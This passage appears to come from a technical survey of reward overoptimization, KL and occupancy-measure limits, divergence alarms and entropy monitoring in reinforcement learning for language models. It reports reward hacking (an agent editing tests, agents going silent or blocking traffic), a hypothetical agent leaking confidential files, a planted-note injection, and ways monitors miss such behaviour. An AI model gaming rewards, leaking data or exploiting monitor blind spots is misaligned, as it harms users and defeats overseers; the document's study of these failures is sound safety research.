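Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Tracking the true reward would have required many human judgements, so Gao et al. used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

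They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength). Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. The best-of-$n$ formula implies that the gold score is back at its starting level at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

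One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 1,000, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. That sentence had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge", but its gold score was below zero.

These results suggest that a KL limit below the peak would prevent the decline, but the peak is hard to locate in advance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so a limit tuned on one method doesn't transfer to the other. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold model also leaves out any gap between what people label as good and what they want.

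Later work extended the curves to other methods and to the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's comparisons were used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

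Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

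where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend a budget that grows like $\ln(pM)$. If $p$ is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support about 8 nats, and ten times as much data supports only 2.3 nats more. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variance. It tells developers when extra KL stops paying, but it is a ceiling on the gain and puts no limit on the harm.

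### Rare outputs with extreme scores

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed matters a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error, and shows that how useful a KL limit is depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls off under the reference policy.

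A general inequality explains the connection. For any quantity $X$ and any $t > 0$,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{tX}\right].$$

If $X$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference, the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A small budget then allows only a small rise in the average error. Aouad and colleagues use the same step to derive the part of their ceiling that depends on $K$.

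An error is heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$, which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The last term of the inequality is then infinite for every $t$, so the inequality gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that no limit exists, because for any target average and any positive KL budget, some policy meets both. For any $c > 0$, one such policy raises the total probability of all outcomes above a high threshold $h$ to $c/h$, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. These outcomes add at least about $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is roughly $(c/h)\ln(1/\Pr(X>h))$, which shrinks to zero as $h$ grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than $h$.

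As a numerical example, let $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$ under the reference policy, let $V$ be independent of $X$, and take $c = 10$. The last column shows the largest rise possible at the same KL if the error were normal with standard deviation 1, a slightly wider spread than that of the heavy-tailed error.

| Threshold | Probability above it, reference | Probability above it, new policy | KL in nats | Rise in average proxy reward | Largest rise with normal error |
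|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10,000,000 | $10^{-21}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 |

The true utility stays the same in every row because the new policy selects outputs only by their error, which is independent of utility. If the high-error outputs were also harmful, the KL budget would still limit how often they occur, to 1% of runs or fewer in this example. But it would not limit the average harm if the severity of harm had a heavy tail. A trading agent's losses might have a heavy tail, for example, and its average loss could then rise by any amount within any KL budget.

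The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the third row, training would have to find outputs that the reference policy produces once in $10^{21}$ runs. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under a KL penalty.

They also prove that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens. This result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, utility is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so selecting strongly for high scores cannot push average utility much above 1.

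To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, while the Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

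This is evidence that two chat reward models have light-tailed rewards, though the search could not cover all possible texts. The result also does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since errors that are light-tailed and independent of utility should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility, so that outputs with inflated scores also tend to be bad.

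Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward, but the programming agent still learned to edit the tests even though its reward was bounded between 0 and 1. Bounding can also create a new flaw. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

### A reference that only imitates the trusted policy

Developers often trust human behaviour and use a network trained to imitate it as the reference policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to this imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. This can happen even when the imitator closely matches the people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because its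 data cannot rule it out. The divergence of the people from the imitator, which imitation training minimises, is about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts people's actions using a weighted mixture of all computable models of their behaviour. It gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights as it observes more actions. According to the theorem, once something unprecedented happens, an agent can pursue nearly maximal reward with only a limited KL divergence from the imitator, whatever the people would have done.

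1. Take any model in the mixture and write a variant that behaves identically until a chosen event $E$ occurs and pursues nearly maximal reward afterwards.
2. The variant needs some number $\Delta$ of extra bits of program, to describe the reward, the event, the target value and a search procedure. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. As long as $E$ has never occurred, both versions have made the same predictions, so no observation has reduced the variant's share.
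4. When $E$ occurs, variants of this kind hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the mixture. An agent that follows them diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats over the rest of its run.

If the extra code were 1,000 bits long, it would add at most 693 nats of divergence. A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows that much after 693,000 tokens. More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

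This result depends on strong assumptions: the imitator is an ideal one that no one can build, the agent can find a nearly optimal policy, and a simple unprecedented event occurs while the agent is running. The conclusion is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues argue from other work on flawed objectives. The event bound still holds relative to the imitator, but the estimate of $p$, the event's probability under the reference, fails because tests in familiar situations cannot show how often the imitator would do something harmful in a new one.

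Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. It served as the reference policy and also played a student in conversations of 256 tokens. The agent played the teacher and earned reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They built the agent's policy network so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

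The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and after a few silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Most of the KL divergence therefore came at the start, and staying silent added very little. With a 20-nat limit, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%.

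A 10-nat budget can make a behaviour certain only if the reference already produces it in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agents had probably diverged from human behaviour by more than their budget. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, although the average KL per token was lower. The experiment supports the claim that training amplifies simple behaviours that an imitator fails to rule out, but it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviours are generally simple.

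Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the reward-maximising policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent take, in 1% of runs, an action that the trusted policy never takes, whereas any finite KL limit forbids that action.

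They propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the people that is plausible given the data. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator assigns 0.6 and 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. As long as the true model is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The probability of asking for help falls over time, fast enough that the sum of its cubes is finite. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, so there are no experimental results.

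### Limiting the situations that an agent reaches

A small change in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward penalises the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The action probabilities barely differ, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

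They therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ gives the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps weighted less. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ be the improvements of the new policy over the reference in proxy and true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

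$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

The result follows from splitting the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder of variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

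Chi-squared divergence also detects the policies that exploit heavy tails. In the numerical example above, it rises from about 100,000 in the first row to about a billion in the third, while KL divergence falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL divergence to occupancy measures would not help, because the weakness lies in KL divergence itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments, subtracting a divergence penalty from the reward. In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward is average speed and the true reward depends on commute time. An agent trained on the proxy alone blocks the on-ramp so that cars on the motorway can drive faster. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

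| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy reward, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on state–action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
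| Language model with learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalties on actions prevented the collapse in every environment but brought almost no improvement, or none, in the pandemic and glucose environments. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. They are the same for a language model that gives a single response, because its actions do not lead to further situations. For each method, these comparisons use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not select without observing the true reward.

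Using the guarantee requires knowing that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, so someone must measure the true reward on at least a sample of that policy's behaviour. The guarantee covers only the average reward, which a policy can improve while making a rare disaster more common. Occupancy is also hard to estimate, because no formula gives it for a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's, and keep retraining it as the policy changes. The discriminator estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, and the penalty exponentiates this estimate, which magnifies any error. From 10,000 sampled states, a discriminator can hardly distinguish a state that the reference visits once in a million steps from one that it visits once in a billion, yet the two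 contribute very differently to the divergence. The proved bound applies only to the exact divergence, not to this estimate.

### Divergence as an alarm

Divergence can also be used to detect bad policies, and this needs no theorem as long as divergence separates them from good ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with a benchmark named Polynomaly. They had found that larger policies sometimes switch abruptly to a new behaviour, such as blocking the on-ramp, which raises the proxy reward and sharply lowers the true one. In the benchmark, a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable without seeing the true reward.

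The detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same states. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint, or the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Each detector takes the mean or range of these values over a run. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

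| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
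| Pandemic response, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range did much better than the mean in the pandemic task, perhaps because the problematic policies departed sharply from the trusted one at only a few moments. But a developer would need labelled failures to choose a detector. The samples are also very small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so a score of 81% means the detector ranked 17 correctly. The error rates were measured on 74 policies in two simulators, and Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in training would also have to withstand a policy optimised against it.

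### Whether it matters that KL ignores meaning

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), objects that KL is "fundamentally oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift". A new habit of flattering users can produce the same KL value as a new habit of using bullet points. The survey concludes that KL cannot reliably detect emerging misbehaviour during training, because a policy can exploit a rare feature that the reward model scores highly while hardly changing the total KL.

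This objection is right about using KL as an alarm, and the uneven Polynomaly scores fit it, although those detectors used other divergences. It is weaker against using KL as a limit. The event bound holds for every event because it ignores meaning, and optimisation cannot break it. Exploiting rare features also requires more divergence than exploiting common ones. If the reference produces a feature once in a thousand responses, making it appear in every response requires 6.9 nats per response. That looks small only as an average per token, which is less than 0.009 nats for a response of 800 tokens.

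The objection is strongest for features that are already common. If the reference flatters the user in 5% of responses, a limit of 1.5 nats per response allows flattery in about 70% of them, and a limit of 0.1 nats allows it in about 17%. If the reference leaks data in one in a million responses, the 0.1-nat limit keeps leaks to about 1.2%. A strict limit on total divergence therefore gives some protection against rare, severe events. To catch flattery or padding, developers need a measurement that depends on what the response contains, such as a direct test for the behaviour or a reading of the network's internal activations.

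## Entropy and other measures of the agent's uncertainty

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the available actions, so computing it requires only the agent's own probabilities, whereas divergence requires a second policy to compare with. A constraint can set a minimum entropy, so that training does not make the agent too predictable, or a maximum, so that the agent stops and asks a person when it has no clear preference among its options.

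### Token entropy

When the agent is about to write a token in context $h_t$, its entropy is

$$H(h_t) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid h_t)\,\ln \pi(y \mid h_t).$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens are equally likely. Suppose the file-sending agent sends its summary to the finance team with probability 0.7, asks the user with probability 0.2 and sends the summary to an outside address with probability 0.1. The three terms of the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats out of a maximum of 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.11.

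The entropy shown on a training dashboard is an average over many tokens, commonly computed in one of two ways. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools the tokens of all responses, while *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first. For one response of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats and another of 100 tokens at 0.6 nats, the first method gives 0.15 and the second gives 0.35, so anyone setting a limit has to specify which average it uses. Either average can hide the decision that matters. If the agent is certain of every word in a 1,000-token run except the recipient, where it is split evenly between two addresses, the average is only 0.0007 nats.

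Logging entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes a probability for every token before it picks one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the calculation in two lines of code. Unlike measuring divergence, measuring entropy doesn't require a second network.

For some agents, entropy carries no information. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies flow-based generators, which turn random noise into an output through many small steps, each adding Gaussian noise of a preset size. The entropy of a Gaussian step in $d$ dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Training changes the centre of each step, which does not appear in this formula, so the entropy stays constant however much the outputs change. Those changes therefore cannot trigger a limit on entropy.

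### Why training lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce a language model's entropy. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that gives each action its own adjustable score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities.

1. The algorithm compares the reward for each action $a$ with the policy's average reward. The difference is the advantage $A(a)$.
2. With learning rate $\eta$, an average update changes the score of $a$ by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. Actions that the agent takes often therefore move the most.
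3. Raising the score of $a$ slightly changes the entropy by $-\pi(a)\,(\ln\pi(a) + H)$ per unit. This is negative if the action is already fairly likely and positive if it is rare.
4. Summing over all actions gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \sum_a \pi(a)^2 A(a)\,(\ln \pi(a) + H) = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

In the example above, suppose that only sending to the finance team earns a reward. The formula gives a change of $-0.099\,\eta$, so entropy falls. If only the outside send earns a reward, the change is $+0.032\,\eta$, and entropy rises until the outside send has become common. Hao and colleagues sort the possible updates into four cases:

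| | Action already likely | Action rare |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Worse than average | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower a policy's entropy, but it usually lowers it. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain that if a model's likely answers already tend to be right, advantage and probability are positively correlated, and training sharpens the distribution. A sharper policy also tries fewer alternatives, so it discovers fewer of the rare successes that would widen it again. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and saw entropy drop from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps. The drop was almost the same when they made only one update per batch of fresh samples, so that no update used stale data.

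The covariance formula explains the direction of entropy changes better than their size. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that their covariance term matched the observed entropy differences exactly. Hao and colleagues compared that estimate with the true change at individual tokens in three models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. Their own estimate, which doesn't assume that all prompts in a batch have the same entropy, reached a correlation of only about 0.4. A monitor should measure entropy directly, because an estimate can predict the average over a batch well while missing most of the variation among tokens.

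### Settings that change the trend

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) identifies three factors that control how fast entropy falls: the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training data. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once its ratio to the old probability passes $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ or $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. The limits mostly affect rare tokens, whose ratios change fastest. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28 let the probabilities of rare successful tokens rise further and prevented entropy from collapsing. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ by the same amount let training suppress rare unsuccessful tokens further and produced the steepest fall in entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement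 Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing each limit in turn.

More updates per batch strengthened whichever trend the clipping produced, and less diverse data made the collapse worse. Jin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every ratio stayed within the clipping range, one update could reduce entropy in a given context by at most the fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. This follows from the concavity of entropy. If $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ is 0.2, no probability falls by more than a fifth, so the new policy is a mixture of 80% of the old policy and 20% of something else, and it keeps at least 80% of the old entropy. These reductions compound, so ten updates at the limit would leave only 11% of the original entropy. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the range, since it only removes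 the incentive to move a sampled token's ratio further.

They also traced part of the collapse to rounding. Common training software stores log probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding error makes the computed ratios slightly too large on average. Rare tokens from successful attempts then reach the upper limit too early, and the lower limit restrains tokens from failed attempts less than intended. Correcting the numerical problems was enough to reach 79% on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Developers who monitor entropy can therefore catch a software fault that the reward curve does not show.

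### How closely performance follows entropy

Across eleven models trained without any control on entropy, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score on a validation test and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The highest score the formula allows is $b - a$, at zero entropy. If a run starts at 0.5 nats and has fallen to 0.1, the formula implies that it has already made 84% of its possible gain. In these runs, Cui and colleagues found that 73% of the entropy and 76% of the eventual improvement were used up in the first 200 updates, a twelfth of the training. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

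The formula describes runs in which nobody intervenes. With intervention, performance can improve without the usual loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. Across seven tests, their rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions, and most were weak. Cui and colleagues' own two methods restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, the better method raises a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 while keeping entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run.

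### What an entropy floor protects

A floor on entropy mainly protects exploration. Many algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and if the attempts are nearly identical, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that the length of the reward gradient for the simplified policy is at most twice the entropy, so low entropy also limits learning there. This matters for safety because an agent that has become almost certain to take a harmful action rarely tries anything else, so further training of this kind will have difficulty correcting it.

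Verma logged an entropy collapse in a search agent with 4 billion parameters, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts became alike and learning stalled, but the run did not crash and its reward could still look acceptable. Verma then tried a fixed entropy bonus, which failed at every setting because small bonuses let the collapse return and large ones made the text incoherent. Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse. Withholding updates from the few tokens with the highest covariance worked better, and entropy settled near 0.73 before drifting down towards 0.64 by step 750. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful progress, and Verma advises against interpreting entropy without a validation score.

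Two other papers support that advice. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a model that started with higher entropy solved more geometry problems than two lower-entropy models when each had 16 attempts per problem. It led them by 5.2 and 2.0 percentage points, but only the larger difference was statistically clear. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems even though its entropy had fallen almost to zero early in training. Another model, trained with a method designed to preserve entropy, saw its score drop from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps.

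Token entropy can rise while the agent's strategies become less varied. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives an example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy over strategies drops from 2.77 to 2.14. This can happen when a policy settles on fewer strategies but varies the wording of each. A constraint that sets a minimum token entropy would have treated this change as an improvement.

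A floor may also protect calibration, meaning that the model gives higher probability to answers that are more likely to be right. Jin and colleagues compared the average log probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Training raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident and its confidence became less informative. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made this effect worse, while two positive bonuses reduced it, the larger one by more. This is an observed association in a single model, but it matters for monitoring because any detector that relies on the agent's uncertainty at inference becomes less reliable if training has made the agent confident about everything.

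In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence could substitute for correctness by rewarding language models only for low entropy. Most models improved for about 20 steps, largely because they followed the required answer format more often. Their performance then declined, eventually below its starting level. Two related rewards, the average log probability of the text and its divergence from a uniform distribution, produced a similar pattern.

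### Semantic entropy

A model can be quite sure of an answer's content but unsure how to phrase it. Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty without counting variation in phrasing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, 2024) brought this three-step method to wide attention.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
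2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the probabilities of the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples.

Suppose the file-sending agent gives ten answers when asked who should receive the summary. If six name the finance team in various words, three name an outside consultant and one says the recipient is unclear, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten name the finance team but no two use the same words, the semantic entropy is zero, whereas the entropy over exact wordings is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

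Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect false statements that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it cannot detect falsehoods the model learned during training, because the model will repeat those in every sample.

Sampling ten answers requires about ten times as much text generation as producing one. Grouping them takes up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, although comparing each answer with only one member of each group reduces this number. Agents make many decisions, which multiplies the computation. Sampling ten proposals at each of 50 tool calls requires 500 generations per run. The monitor must also collect the proposals without executing them.

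Several variants need less computation. A monitor can sample only before irreversible calls, such as those that send messages to outside recipients. It can compare the structured fields of tool calls directly, since checking whether two calls have the same recipient and attachment doesn't require a language model. It can also read the token entropy at the recipient field alone, which requires no extra samples but counts different spellings of one address as different choices. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the network's activations, so the monitor needs no further samples at runtime.

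A small sample also limits what the monitor can detect. If the agent would choose the outside address 5% of the time, ten samples will contain no such choice about 60% of the time, and the measured semantic entropy may then be zero. Sampling this way gives no useful information about a leak that happens once in a million runs.

### From uncertainty to safety

Entropy depends only on the set of action probabilities, not on which action has which probability. The table shows this for five versions of the file-sending agent after it has read a confidential file.

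| Agent | Send to finance team | Ask the user | Send outside | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Reliable | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Almost always leaks | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.11 |
| Trained on a flawed reward | 25.2% | 7.2% | 67.6% | 0.80 |
| Undecided between safe actions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

A ceiling of 0.5 nats allows the agent that almost always leaks and stops the one that never leaks. A floor of 0.5 nats stops the reliable agent and allows the one that leaks in two thirds of cases. No combination of the two limits can separate the second row from the third.

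The fourth row shows the result of training with a moderate KL penalty when only outside sends earn a reward. As the penalty weakens, the probability of a leak rises steadily from 10%. Entropy first climbs to 0.99 nats and then falls, returning to its original value when the probability of a leak reaches 67.6%. At that point, the divergence from the original agent is 0.96 nats for this one decision, so a divergence monitor would have a clear signal. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives the general condition for the initial rise in entropy, which is that the rewarded actions tend to be unlikely under the original policy. Reward hacks that begin as rare behaviour meet this condition.

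There is a simple reason why the two measures differ so much. For $n$ possible actions,

$$H(\pi) = \ln n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}).$$

An entropy floor is therefore a limit on divergence in which the reference is a policy that picks actions at random. The event bound for KL still holds, but it starts from how often a random policy causes harm, and nobody has reason to trust a random policy. If $q$ is the probability of one particular harmful action, the floor implies only that

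$$H \le -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q) + (1-q)\ln(n-1).$$

With three actions, an entropy floor of 0.8 nats allows the probability $q$ of a single action to be as high as 71%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same floor allows a single token to have a probability of about 95%.

Semantic entropy has the same weakness because it also ignores which group is harmful. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the quarterly document with a false new address for the finance team. If the agent relies on the note, all ten samples name the attacker's address and the semantic entropy is zero. An attacker who controls part of the context can therefore make the agent both wrong and confident. High semantic entropy can be equally misleading, for example when a user asks for three drafts to choose from and any of them would do.

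Uncertainty is still useful for a narrower class of accidents. If the document gives two conflicting addresses, the agent's samples may split between them, and pausing to ask the user could prevent a leak. An error rate measured for such a detector would apply to accidents of that type, but would provide little information about leaks that occur when the agent's uncertainty is low. Choosing the threshold is a separate statistical problem.

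### Entropy combined with penalties for failure

The best case for a connection between entropy and safety comes from control problems in which the designers can say exactly what counts as failure. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, train agents to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\big(r_t + \alpha H_t - p\,c_t\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $H_t$ the policy's entropy in the current state, $c_t$ a signal of failure and $\gamma < 1$ a discount on later steps. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy, and $p$ is the penalty for failure.

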